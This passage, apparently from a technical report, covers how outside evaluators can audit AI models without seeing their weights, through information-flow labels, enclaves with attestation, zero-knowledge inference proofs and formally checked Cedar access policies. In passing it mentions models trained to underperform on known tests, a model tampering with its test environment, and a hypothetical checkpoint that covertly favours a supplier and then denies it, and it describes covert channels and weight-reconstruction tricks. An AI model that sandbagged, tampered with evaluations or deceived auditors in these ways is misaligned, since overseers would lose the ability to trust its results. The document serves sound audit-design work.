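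A reasonable compromise is to make the wall depend on the type of access. People who read a model's internals or its training methods could face a strict wall, since that knowledge would help a competitor most. Carla and Dan's hacking tests require only queries, so each of them could serve both developers if they used separate programs and accounts. The wall in Brewer and Nash's model never expires, but this one could end when the information loses its value, for example a year after North retires the model.

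With strict information barriers, two separate teams could also miss a weakness shared by two developers' models that someone who had examined both might notice. An evaluator that can serve only one developer also depends on that developer for its income, which makes it less independent.

### Redaction of a public report

A draft audit report combines information from the model, the test prompts and the evaluator's analysis, so its label includes both owners' policies. Redaction declassifies the draft so that it can be published. Sandhu describes this kind of arrangement as an exception to the lattice. Secret information may flow to the public through a sanitising process, but never directly.

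The four parts of a release rule also apply to redaction. The developer may remove only passages that depend on its own data, so it cannot delete a description of the evaluator's methods. But most findings depend on the model, so the label alone would let the developer remove those too. The parties should therefore agree before the audit that certain results, such as the verdict and the average score, will stay in the report. They should also set a deadline for the developer's review so that a slow review cannot block the report.

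Redactions can reveal what they are meant to hide. If the developer blacks out only bad scores, a reader can infer that every blacked-out score is bad. This is an implicit flow, like Ana's empty message to Ben. The developer should redact by type of information, such as all layer numbers and all probe weights, regardless of whether a particular value is embarrassing.

Readers can sometimes also calculate a missing number from the ones that remain. Suppose a report divides its prompts into four groups of equal size and gives an overall failure rate of 12%. It lists rates of 5%, 8% and 10% for three groups and blacks out the fourth. The missing rate is

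4 × 12 − (5 + 8 + 10) = 25%.

The developer has to remove the overall rate too, or accept that readers can deduce the fourth rate. Noninterference doesn't prevent this, because Goguen and Meseguer explicitly exclude deductions from information the reader is allowed to have. Someone has to check each draft against everything the evaluator and developer have already published.

### Covert channels

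Labels control the routes that a system's designers recognise as ways to send data. A covert channel is a route that nobody intended for communication. Denning excluded such channels from her model and gave a program's effect on the system's load as an example.

Suppose someone has hidden malicious code in a software library that Ana's script uses. The code cannot write to Ben's folder, but it can keep a shared processor busy for one second to send a 1 and leave it idle for one second to send a 0. A program in Ben's account reads the message by measuring how fast its own work runs. At one bit per second, sending the pass/fail verdict would take one second, the model's width about 15 seconds, the full score table nearly two hours, a single activation vector three days and a 1 TB weight file about 250,000 years. Like the limit on outgoing data, the low speed protects the weights but not small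 secrets.

The developer can remove this channel by running each evaluator's jobs on separate hardware, which costs more because some of the hardware will sit idle. It can also release results at a fixed time, so that their timing does not reveal how long the computation took. Checking the program's code in advance does not catch every covert channel. Myers and Liskov, who built their labels into a version of Java, acknowledge that this language misses some that are hard to identify in the code.

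A public report can also leak information. An author who can choose between "large" and "big" in 100 places can hide 100 bits in a text that looks harmless. Fixed templates and rounded numbers leave less room for hidden messages, but they also make unexpected findings harder to explain.

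## Running evaluators' code without handing over the weights

In an audit, the machine that enforces the labels usually belongs to the developer, so de facto white-box access has to keep the evaluator from taking the weights and also assure the evaluator that the developer ran the right test on the right model and did not keep the questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that protections for the evaluator get too little attention, and that without privacy for evaluators, their independence and results are hard to trust. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer that knew the questions could train its model to underperform on them.

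### Four ways to test a model that someone else holds

One option is a research API that runs researchers' code on a model's internals. NDIF, the US National Deep Inference Fabric, offers this remotely for large open models through NNsight, a Python library for inspecting neural networks. A researcher writes code as if the model were on her own laptop. NNsight sends the steps to NDIF's server, which carries them out while the model runs and returns the values she asked to save. For Ana's probe, the code would take the activations of layer 40, compute the deception score and save only the score.

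NDIF exists to share expensive hardware. Anyone can download the models it hosts, so it has no reason to hide their weights. A developer that copied the design for a private model would need a gateway that blocks users from saving a weight matrix, or both the input and output activations of one. Ana would have to trust that the numbers came from the model she asked about.

Evaluators can also work in a room in the developer's building, on a machine with no outside connection. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of isolated environment, physical or digital, a "clean room". They also describe "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but have no part in their organisation's competitive decisions. Removing a terabyte of weights from the room would be hard, because someone would have to smuggle out a drive. But visitors could still memorise small details, such as the width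 of a layer. They also have to trust a computer that the developer set up, in a room that the developer could be monitoring.

The developer's staff can also read a script that the evaluator submits, run it and return the output. This needs almost no new technology, but the evaluator has to trust the developer with the questions, the run and the result. She can partly test the developer's honesty by having it run the same script on an open model and repeating that run herself, but a match would show only that the developer was honest about the open model.

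It would help to have a neutral host that both sides trust with the model and the test. *TRUCE* (2024) includes this option in its comparison of ways to keep benchmarks private. But few developers would give such a host their best model. An enclave replaces the host with a computer whose memory its operator cannot read.

| Arrangement | What the developer relies on | What the evaluator relies on |
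|---|---|---|
| Research API | Its gateway, to catch requests that add up to the weights | The developer, to use the right model, return true values and not keep the prompts |
| On-site room | The visitors, not to memorise or smuggle out secrets | The developer's computer and the privacy of the room |
| Submitted code | Its reviewers, to notice a leak hidden in a script | The developer, for everything |
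| Enclave | The chip maker, the company that houses the machine and the approved software | The same |

### Attestation step by step

Neither side should send a secret to an enclave before checking what the enclave will do with it. Attestation makes this check possible. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure that would work as follows for Ana:

1. At the factory, the chip maker burns secret numbers into the chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
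2. When the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. The hashes together form the measurement.
3. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys for this session.
4. Ana sends a nonce, a random number that she uses only once.
5. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement, the session's public key and the nonce.
6. Ana checks the signature against the maker's certificate, the nonce against her own and the measurement against the value she expects.
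7. If everything matches, she opens an encrypted connection with the session key and sends her prompts. The developer makes the same checks before it sends the weights.

A common way to combine the hashes in step 2 is

mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(layer i)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. A change in any layer changes every later value, so Ana needs to compare only the last one.

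Each check stops a different trick. An ordinary server cannot produce the signature. An old report, made before someone changed the software, would contain the wrong nonce. The session key stops an attacker from showing Ana a report from one machine while collecting her prompts on another.

Ana also needs to know which measurement to expect. If the software is open and always compiles to the same file, anyone can rebuild it and compute the hash. Ana can leave that work to others, since one honest person publishing a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. The chip's firmware is closed, so she has to trust the manufacturer for that layer.

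Attestation shows which software an enclave is running, but not whether that software is safe. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that allows remote login. Its attestation report would be correct, but an administrator could still log in afterwards and change the code. The enclave therefore needs an operating system with no remote login, keyboard or screen, and its programs must be unable to send messages freely. It should also sign the results before they leave, as in the design in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), so that nobody can alter a score on its way to the evaluator.

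Early enclaves had too little memory for large models, but current hardware can protect an entire virtual machine and its graphics processor (GPU). MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that these virtual machines are meant to work like ordinary ones, so developers no longer have to write special software for them.

### The double-blind pilot

In 2024 Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) rehearsed an evaluation in an enclave, using a public model, GPT-2, and public biology questions. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the run took under two hours, and each side could approve or refuse every computation.

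On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot in which both sides used real confidential material. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare the usual arrangement to an exam whose questions the student may have seen. The non-profit evaluator AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test of the same model with its own prompts on harmful content in a Singaporean context.

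The AVERI test used one Nvidia H100 GPU in Google's cloud. PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined, managed the exchange. Either party may start the enclave, and the only extra power that party gets is to switch it off. Each party can upload a mock version of its model or benchmark so that the other can write compatible code. Both then upload the real assets and their programs, and the enclave runs a program only after both have approved it.

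Approval is difficult when the code itself is secret. Google did not want to reveal how it runs Gemini, and an evaluator may want to hide its scoring method. Trask and colleagues' solution relies on secret code being made of ordinary operations, such as adding and multiplying matrices, which are not secret. A party may hide part of its program if the enclave confirms that the hidden part calls only operations on an agreed list, none of which can send data out. The reviewer then knows the hidden code cannot open a network connection, without knowing what it computes.

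That argument does not apply to the result, which all parties have agreed to release from the enclave. A hidden scoring program could encode weights in the decimals of a score, so the parties would still have to limit what the program can read and return.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that the evaluators could not see Gemini's weights and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the replies. AVERI encrypted the prompts, and its staff decrypted and scored the replies. All of this comes from organisations that took part in the evaluation. Their technical report describes the procedure but gives no scores, so it can't be used to judge Gemini.

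Trask and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. AVERI could not inspect all of the code, because rewriting Gemini's software to use only open-source operations would have taken too much engineering. The list of permitted operations did not cover all of the code either. AVERI knew this and accepted it. The operating system's source is open, but outsiders cannot rebuild the exact file because building it requires Google's private signing keys. Google's service also signed and verified the attestation report, so AVERI had to trust Google as the model's owner, the cloud provider and part of the verification path.

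The pilot still protects well against accidents, such as test prompts ending up in a log and later in training data, but less well against a developer determined to cheat. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the hardware did. Models with more than a trillion parameters will need many connected GPUs instead of one.

Trask and colleagues also speculate that an enclave could stop a model that tampers with its own test environment, because the hash would no longer match. Standard attestation alone would not do this, since it measures software as it loads and does not detect later changes in memory.

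### Activations inside an enclave

The pilot released replies for scoring, but not activations. A test by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, came closer to what a probe needs. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report that Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave with eight H200 GPUs and read the model's activations with vllm-lens, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute. Tinfoil, which published the article, provided the enclave software.

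The enclave made this work 33% to 38% slower. Most of the slowdown came from an interaction between the enclave and the tool. A model normally runs from a recording: the processor stores the hundreds of instructions needed for one token and replays them with a single command. The recording skips the code that copies activations, so vllm-lens switches it off and the processor sends each instruction separately. In an enclave, traffic between the processor and the GPU is encrypted, which adds a small delay to every message. One set of timings shows the effect:

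| How the model ran | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a recording | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| One instruction at a time | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| One instruction at a time, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

For GLM-5.1, the increase was about 7% with the recording and 33% with vllm-lens. These percentages exclude the larger slowdown from switching off the recording, which made the model about 3.5 times slower even on an ordinary server. The full combination took nearly five times as long as normal use. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest switching off the recording only for the layers under study, which nobody had yet tried. Even a fivefold slowdown is acceptable for an audit of a few thousand prompts.

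Deciding which data evaluators may take out is a bigger obstacle than speed. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, proposes an architecture for this. Its central part is an Evaluation Instrumentation Interface, a standard set of operations that gives evaluators analytical signals but not the raw parameters. A governed egress pipeline controls what data leaves and limits how much an evaluator could extract. The paper also proposes three deployment topologies, which distribute trust differently to encourage more developers to take part.

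The ICML paper presents the enclave technology as ready for production and the instrumentation layer as a design that still has to be built and tested, and it recommends a small pilot facility. The instrumentation layer has to prevent evaluators from combining permitted readings to reconstruct the weights, so the choice of operations matters as much as the encryption around them. Pour Demain's own white paper lists four operations for a similar system: capturing activations, steering, tracing which parts of the network handle each token, and reading gradients with respect to the input.

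### INTCC and interactive work

Attestation works best for a program that both sides approve before it starts. But Ana looks at a first result, changes the probe and runs it again, and every change would need another review. Bing and colleagues designed INTCC for this kind of iterative work, although their users fine-tune models on someone else's private data.

INTCC divides the enclave into an untrusted controller, which runs the user's code, and a runtime, which holds the private data and whose software the parties can attest. When the user asks for a piece of data, the runtime returns a handle, a random identifier that reveals nothing about the contents. Suppose Ana's activations have handle 83 and her probe has handle 12. To compute the scores, her program sends "apply 12 to 83". The runtime does the calculation, keeps the scores and returns a handle for them, say 40. Ana can write normal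 Python because stand-in objects in the controller translate her commands.

Five labels determine what she may eventually see. They run from strictest to loosest:

| Label | Kind of data | Required before release |
|---|---|---|
| H | Raw private data | Stays inside |
| T | Data with identifying details | Masking or anonymisation |
| A | Intermediate results | Averaging over a batch |
| N | Averages | Random noise |
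| L | Harmless data | Nothing |

As in Denning's model, a result normally takes the strictest label among its inputs. Only approved functions, listed in a register, can lower a label. For example, one adds noise and changes N to L, and another anonymises text and changes T to L. The runtime has a single exit, which passes only data labelled L and returns handles for everything else.

Noisy results can still be useful. In one test, a user had to set a maximum text length for training on 2,000 news articles. The true length at the 90th percentile was 1,539 tokens, and the noisy answer was 1,556. With either figure, the user would set the maximum to 2,048.

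INTCC also gives the data's owner evidence that the runtime followed the rules. The runtime keeps a log τ of every operation, with the labels of its inputs and output and whether anything left. At the end it computes

C = SHA-256(τ)

and puts C in the attestation report. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Here the statement is that a log with hash C obeys all the rules. The owner learns that no forbidden data left, but not which operations the user ran. This would suit an evaluator who wants to keep her method secret from the developer.

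In Bing and colleagues' system, fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took about 4.5% longer than in an ordinary enclave. On 10,000 examples, the overhead fell to between 0.75% and 0.9% for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, because much of the added time does not grow with the job. These figures leave out the overhead of the enclave itself. When the researchers attacked their own system, it blocked every attempt to print private data, save it to a file or send it over the internet, and an audit detected training steps that a dishonest cloud provider had skipped. They exclude covert channels, such as the time an operation takes.

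INTCC protects training data from whoever does the fine-tuning. Protecting weights from an evaluator would require different labels and release functions. Noise hides one person's record in an average because the record hardly affects it. Noise is less suitable for protecting weights, because an evaluator could repeat a measurement and average the noise away.

For example, a developer could label the weights and activations H and register a function that multiplies activations by a probe and returns one rounded score per prompt. The runtime would also have to count releases and record what earlier ones revealed. INTCC's labels apply to one object at a time, so they would not prevent two permitted releases from together revealing a matrix. The proof would not rule this out either, since it shows only that the runtime followed the rules, not that the rules were adequate.

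Registered functions also limit exploration. If Ana invents a new kind of probe, someone has to approve it before she can use it. Bing and colleagues suggest that users could one day upload their own release functions, each with a formal proof that it obeys the policy, and the runtime would check the proofs automatically.

### Attacks on the hardware

Security specialists are less confident about enclaves than the ICML proposal is. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, concludes that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications but is still valuable as an additional layer of defence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that it is unclear how well current versions resist deliberate attack, and that evaluations may need new chips.

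In 2025 academic researchers demonstrated several attacks that require physical access to a server. They placed a cheap circuit board between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. These servers encrypt the same data at the same address identically every time, so an attacker can recognise repeated values and deduce secrets from them. One team obtained keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can forge a report for a computer that is not an enclave, and the report would pass every check in Ana's procedure.

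Intel and AMD replied that their enclaves are not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. That limit is reasonable when a company rents servers from a cloud provider it broadly trusts, but it matters more in an audit, where one of the parties may own the building. Trask and colleagues write that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to break the enclave's guarantees. If physical attacks work, whoever houses the server (Google, in the pilot) may be able to break them alone.

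The location of the enclave determines who has to trust whom. An enclave in the developer's building puts the evaluator's prompts at risk, while one in the evaluator's building puts the weights at risk. Few developers would agree to the second arrangement, because the weights are worth far more than the prompts. An independent data centre would protect both sides from each other if neither could enter alone. Alternatively, the enclave's server could stay in a room at the developer's site, with both parties sealing the case and watching it on camera.

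### Proofs of which model answered

Even an enclave that works perfectly doesn't prove that the audited model is the one being sold. Attestation measures the software that starts the enclave, but the weights may arrive later, so the developer could upload a safer version than the one it sells. To guard against this, the approved software can hash the weights when they arrive and include the hash in the signed result. Customers then need evidence that the model answering them has the same hash.

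The commercial service could run in enclaves too. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes publishing signed benchmark results in a public registry, so that users can verify that they are dealing with a compliant system. This verification also depends on the hardware.

Cryptography offers an alternative that does not depend on an enclave. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), published on 2 November, presents a system called FlashProve. It uses a zkSNARK, a type of short zero-knowledge proof. The developer first publishes a commitment c, which fixes the weights without revealing them. With each reply y to a prompt x, it can then supply a proof that it knows weights θ such that

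Commit(θ) = c and M(θ, x) = y,

where M stands for running the model. Anyone can check the proof without seeing θ. The method would expose a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, or an attacker who alters the reply on its way to the user.

The obstacle is cost. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times. (MoE, or mixture of experts, is a design in which only part of the network processes each token.) Proving every reply would be far too expensive for a commercial service, but an evaluator could demand proofs for a random sample. If the overhead is all computing time, proving one reply in 1,000 would add 7% to 9.5% to the total. Suppose the developer used a different model for 5% of its replies. A sample of 60 would include at least one of them with probability

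1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

The developer must record every reply in a form it cannot change later, and must not know in advance which replies the evaluator will choose.

*FlashProve-Next* (2026), a follow-up design for commercial APIs, labels each technical claim by the evidence behind it, from computer-checked proofs and measurements to assumptions and open questions. An evaluator would need these labels because the strength of a proof depends on the assumptions about the software that produces it.

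A proof of this kind does not show whether the model is safe, and the developer still sees the evaluator's prompts because it has to answer them. The proof would work best alongside an enclave. AVERI, for instance, could test a model privately in the enclave and record the commitment to its weights, then ask the public service for proofs against the same commitment.

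## A policy for one audit and how to check it

An enclave enforces whatever policy its software contains, so the developer and the evaluators still have to write that policy and make sure it does what they want. The hypothetical audit below shows how they could do this.

Three evaluators have 20 working days, from Monday 5 April to Friday 30 April 2027, to find out whether one checkpoint of a model has a hidden objective. Carla searches with prompts, Ana uses a probe and Ben trains adapters. As in the earlier examples, the model has 100 layers, activations of 16,384 two-byte numbers and 1 TB of weights. It runs in an enclave with the gateway and an honest reference model.

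### The grant in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe how it works. A program sends each request to Cedar's engine, which allows it if at least one `permit` rule matches and no `forbid` rule does. Cedar was not designed for model audits, but a grant could look like this:

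```
// The team may query the audit's models and control exact tokens.
@id("prompts")
permit (
  principal in Team::"audit",
  action in [Action::"query", Action::"setTokens"],
  resource in Group::"auditModels"
);

// Ana may read activations at four points.
@id("probes")
permit (
  principal == User::"ana",
  action == Action::"readActivations",
  resource in Group::"probePoints"
);

// Ben may train 30 adapters on the checkpoint.
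@id("adapters")
@deleteBy("2027-04-30T22:00:00Z")
permit (
  principal == User::"ben",
  action == Action::"trainAdapter",
  resource == Model::"checkpoint"
) when {
  context.runsSoFar < 30 &&
  context.latestFinish <= datetime("2027-04-30T20:00:00Z")
};

// The release program may publish three kinds of result.
@id("release")
permit (
  principal == Program::"release",
  action == Action::"publish",
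  resource is Result
) when {
  ["verdict", "averageScore", "failureRate"].contains(resource.kind)
};

// No access outside the audit's dates or beyond 1 GB in total.
@id("limits")
forbid (principal in Team::"audit", action, resource)
unless {
  context.now >= datetime("2027-04-05T00:00:00Z") &&
  context.now < datetime("2027-05-01T00:00:00Z") &&
  context.bytesAfterThis <= 1000000000
};

// The developer's staff may not use test data.
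@id("testItems")
forbid (
  principal in Team::"developer",
  action,
  resource in Group::"testData"
);
```

The group "probePoints" contains the outputs of layers 40 and 100 in both the checkpoint and the reference model. "auditModels" contains those two models and Ben's adapters. "testData" contains the test prompts, Ben's training examples and everything computed from them. This includes the adapters, so the developer's staff cannot query an adapter to find out what Ben trained it to do. A real grant would identify people by unique codes instead of names, because Cedar's documentation warns that if a company reuses a name, the new person gets the previous person's access.

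Cedar's *datetime extension* (2024) explains that the language has no clock, so the gateway has to send the current time with each request. The gateway also has to count the bytes and training runs. Cedar cannot delete anything, and it ignores the `@deleteBy` annotation when it decides a request, so a separate program has to read the annotation and delete the adapters.

An error can also disable the "limits" rule. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that Cedar leaves a rule out of the decision if the rule causes an error. Skipping a `permit` rule is safe because the request only loses a permission. But if the gateway omitted the time, Cedar would skip the "limits" rule, and the team would have no deadline and no data budget. To prevent this, the developer can write a schema that requires the time in every request. Cedar's validator then checks the rules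 against the schema, and the gateway must reject any request that does not fit the schema.

### Four properties

The grant looks reasonable, but the two sides need to agree on what would make it correct. Let K_E(s) be everything the evaluators have read by the time the system is in state s, plus everything they can compute from it by known methods. Let K_D(s) be the same for the developer's staff, and let T be midnight at the end of 30 April. The grant should have four properties:

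1. The evaluators cannot get the weights. For every state s that the rules allow and every weight matrix W in the checkpoint, W ∉ K_E(s).
2. Every privilege is dead by day 21. From T onwards, the gateway refuses all the team's requests, no training job is running and no adapter exists.
3. Every planned test can run. At least one permitted sequence of steps completes all the tests before T.
4. The developer cannot read the test items. For every state s, K_D(s) contains nothing from "testData". (Results lose that label when the release program publishes them.)

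The third property, sufficiency, is easy to forget, but a grant that refused every request would satisfy the other three. A developer that checks only for leaks could therefore tighten the rules until the audit was impossible without ever failing a check.

Sufficiency also differs from the other properties in that it requires only one good sequence of steps. That sequence has to include all the tests, because they share a budget and a deadline. The other properties must hold for every possible sequence, so one bad sequence disproves them.

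The fourth property depends on the enclave as well as the policy, because rules alone cannot keep an administrator out of the server's memory.

### Checking every possible request

Testing sample requests finds some mistakes, but nobody can test every possible request. Cedar's analysis tools translate the rules into a logical formula and pass it to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. To check the deadline, the developer has the solver search for a request from the team that is dated 1 May or later and that the grant allows. The solver either finds one or proves that none exists.

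The tools can also compare two policies. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe Zelkova, Amazon's checker for an older policy language. Its users can write a property as a second policy that sets an upper or lower bound on the first. In an audit, the developer could write a ceiling and the evaluators a plan that lists the requests their tests will make. The grant passes if

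plan ⊆ grant ⊆ ceiling,

where each word stands for the set of requests that the policy allows. The evaluators can check the left half themselves with open-source tools, so they don't have to show the developer their plan.

Such a check would have caught a small error in the AWS documentation. *時間型政策支援* ("Time-based policy support") gives an example rule meant to allow refunds throughout January 2025. The rule requires the time to be earlier than 23:59:59 on 31 January, so it refuses refunds in the last second of the month.

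A new restriction can take away access that someone needs. In a larger example from AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, a programmer at a photo-sharing service splits one rule into three to make it easier to read. One of the new rules blocks access to private photos, even for their owners. The comparison tool reports that the new policy is less permissive than the old one.

These checks are fast. Backes and colleagues found that Zelkova answered 99% of questions about real policies in under 160 milliseconds, and Cutler and colleagues report an average of 75.1 milliseconds for Cedar. In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) ran 1,527 queries on eight sample applications in about 23 seconds and found overlapping or redundant rules in three of them. Torlak also proved that five of Cedar's analyses, including the comparison above, never miss a violation or report a false one if the SMT solver is correct.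 Zelkova never misses a violation either, but it can raise false alarms.

The policy engine can have bugs too. Disselkoen and colleagues found four in Cedar's validator while trying to prove it correct. They found 21 more in various components through automated tests, some of which compared the production code with a simpler formal model on millions of random inputs.

AI can help write the rules. In *AutoCedar* (2026), a language model drafts a Cedar policy and repairs it with feedback from Cedar's checker. The final policy was equivalent to a reference policy in 89.0% of 200 cases, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly. The other 22 policies were wrong, so people should review the properties that the checker tests, even if they let AI write the rules.

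### Checking sequences of steps

Cedar judges each request separately. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) notes that this limits Cedar's use when a rule depends on the order of actions. All four properties involve sequences, including the deadline, because a training job can start before the deadline and run past it.

A model checker is a program that explores the sequences of steps a system could take. (The "model" here is a description of the system, not an AI model.) *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, a 2015 article, describes the company's use of TLA+, a mathematical language for describing systems. A model checker found a flaw in the database DynamoDB that could lose customers' data after a particular series of failures and recoveries. The shortest sequence that triggered the flaw had 35 steps, and design reviews, code reviews and extensive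 testing had all missed it.

Alloy, a similar language from MIT, is an alternative. Its analyser checks only examples up to a chosen size, according to *Establishing tool support for a concept DSL* (2025), so it may miss a problem that appears only in a larger one. Amazon's engineers preferred TLA+ because Alloy could not easily represent some of their data. The audit is simple enough for either. Its state consists of the time, what each side knows, the jobs that are running, the adapters that exist and the amounts used. If the description groups similar layers and limits the number of adapters, the TLA+ checker can examine every possible state, even though the general problem is undecidable.

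The closest published test is in *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking* (Shevrin and Margalit, 2023), which looks for attacks that combine several permitted actions. In its main example, an administrator can create new roles but cannot change her own permissions, and only another department may read a certain file store. The rules still allow an attacker who steals her credentials to create a role, give it broad permissions, switch to it, delete the file store's protective policy and read the files.

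In accounts with up to 700 resources, Shevrin and Margalit's checker found planted attacks of one to five steps in under 40 seconds each. A search for a two-step attack across 80 accounts took six and a half minutes. The security team of a large financial institution then ran 141 searches on its own systems before putting them into use. Of these searches, 99 found at least one route to the target, and Shevrin and Margalit estimate that about half the findings needed fixing.

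In one of the errors, someone had copied a policy from another account and left the old account numbers in a rule that denied access, so the rule had no effect. The same mistake could easily happen with evaluators. If the developer reused the grant for its next audit and forgot to change the team's name in the "limits" rule, the new team would have no deadline.

To check sufficiency, the evaluators can have the model checker try to prove that the audit will never finish. If the grant is sufficient, the proof fails, and the counterexample is a timetable that completes every test. Suppose Ben needs all 30 training runs, each run takes six hours and the server handles one at a time. The runs take seven and a half days in total, so he has to start by 08:00 on 23 April, day 15. Checking each request separately would show only that the grant allows each run, not that all 30 can finish in time.

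The timetable may depend on the developer's cooperation. If the developer is allowed to take the server offline for maintenance, the description must include that step, and the tests must still fit in the timetable no matter when the developer takes it. Otherwise the check proves only that the audit can succeed if nothing goes wrong.

The actual gateway may also behave differently from its description. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, by Brooker and Desai, describes PObserve, a tool that compares a system's logs with its formal specification. The evaluators could use the same method to check whether the gateway counted bytes correctly and deleted the adapters on time.

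### A planted error

Suppose the developer makes a mistake in the "probes" rule and writes

```
  resource in Model::"checkpoint"
```

instead of `resource in Group::"probePoints"`. The line looks harmless, since Ana is supposed to probe the checkpoint. But in Cedar, `in` covers everything below an item in the hierarchy, so she may now read activations at every point in every layer, including the input and output of each weight matrix, which is enough to calculate the weights.

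Whether a checker notices depends on what it knows:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Cedar's validator | Passes, because all the names and types are correct |
| Search for a request to read the weights that the grant allows | Finds none, because no rule allows that action |
| Model checker that knows only the permitted actions | Passes, because no sequence of readings includes the weights |
| Model checker that also knows the derivation rule | Fails after three steps |

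The derivation rule is the DERIVE command from the access matrix, rewritten as a step that needs no permission from the gateway:

in(W) ∈ K_E and out(W) ∈ K_E → K_E′ = K_E ∪ {W}.

Here in(W) and out(W) are the activations on either side of the matrix W, and K_E′ is what the evaluators know after the step. With the rule, the checker finds a counterexample in which the evaluators read the input and output and solve for W. Without it, the checker's proof is correct only under the assumption that evaluators cannot do this algebra. Shevrin and Margalit describe the same limitation in their checker, which cannot find an attack that uses a method missing from its description.

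Comparing the grant with the developer's ceiling would also reveal the error if the ceiling allowed only the four probe points, but whoever wrote that ceiling would already have applied the derivation rule in their head. A ceiling that only prohibited reading weights would not reveal the error.

The derivation rule is deliberately strict, because it treats one reading on each side of a matrix as enough to recover it. Recovering a matrix with 16,384 inputs and 16,384 outputs takes about 1.07 GB of readings, slightly more than the audit's data budget, but a matrix with 1,024 outputs takes about 0.57 GB, which fits. A more detailed description could count bytes and accept some grants that the strict rule rejects. The strict rule is simpler, and it still works if someone later raises the budget.

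The corrected grant passes because its four points lie between layers and never on both sides of one matrix. It also allows enough data for Ana's test, which uses 262 MB if she takes 2,000 activation vectors at each point.

### A request for gradients on day 9

By Thursday 15 April, Carla has found that the checkpoint sometimes steers users towards one supplier when they ask for purchasing advice. When asked, it replies that it has no preference. She has tried 400 edited prompts without finding out what triggers the steering, so the team asks for gradients, which could show which words in a prompt affect the recommendation.

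The grant should state how to handle such a request. In this example, the developer's security officer has until the end of the next working day to decide. If the officer refuses or does not answer, the team can appeal to an independent referee named in the grant, who has one more day. The process takes at most two days, a tenth of the audit. The team does not get the requested access while it waits, but can continue its other tests.

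Carla has to show that she needs the privilege. Gradients helped only modestly in the *Pando* experiments, so her best evidence is that the less demanding method, editing prompts, has failed. She should also say what she will do with the gradients and how much data she needs.

The checkers provide the safety evidence, but someone has to update the description first, because it has no derivation rule for gradients. Nobody had access to gradients when it was written. Gradients on both sides of a matrix reveal its weights just as activations do. If the developer added the new permission without the new rule, the developer would repeat the planted error.

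The team first requests gradients at every layer, but this request lacks the first property. The team then asks only for gradients with respect to the input. This is safe for the weights, but 1,000 prompts of 50 tokens would produce 1.6 GB of gradients, which exceeds the budget, so the request lacks the third property. The third version has all four properties. In it, the server uses the gradients to calculate one relevance score per token and returns only the scores, about 100 kB in total.

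The model checker must start from the situation on day 9, including everything the team has already read. For example, a request for log-probabilities over the whole vocabulary would fail because Ana has already read the output of layer 100.

The developer should also compare the old and new grants. AWS's comparison tool gives a separate result for each action. Here it should find that the new grant is more permissive for relevance scores and equivalent for everything else. Any other difference means the edit changed something by accident. The Amazon engineers in the 2015 article likewise valued their formal descriptions because they could quickly find out whether a change to a running system was safe.

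All these checks take seconds or minutes, so most of the two days is for human judgement. The officer may still refuse a request that passes, for instance because relevance scores could help someone write prompts that get around the model's safeguards. The gateway should then store a signed record that neither side can change later:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Request | One relevance score per input token, on the checkpoint, until 30 April |
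| Test | Find what triggers the preference for one supplier |
| Alternatives tried | 400 edited prompts |
| Results of the checks | All four properties hold |
| Decision | Refused by the security officer, 16 April, 15:10; upheld by the referee, 19 April, 11:00 |
| Reason | The scores could help attackers bypass safeguards |
| Effect on the findings | The team can report the preference but not its cause |

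If a request fails a check, the record should include the counterexample so that others can verify it. If the officer never answers, the record should show that instead of a reason. The last field belongs in the public report even if the developer redacts the details of the request. Otherwise, readers may assume that the team looked for the cause and found nothing.

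## What developers grant and what rules ask for

The grant for the hypothetical audit names every operation, every object and an end date. In practice, AI companies describe evaluators' access in announcements and contracts, and evaluators summarise the terms at the top of their reports. Readers can still ask the same questions of these texts as of any access policy: who gets access, what they may do, where the results may go, how long the access lasts and who can change it.

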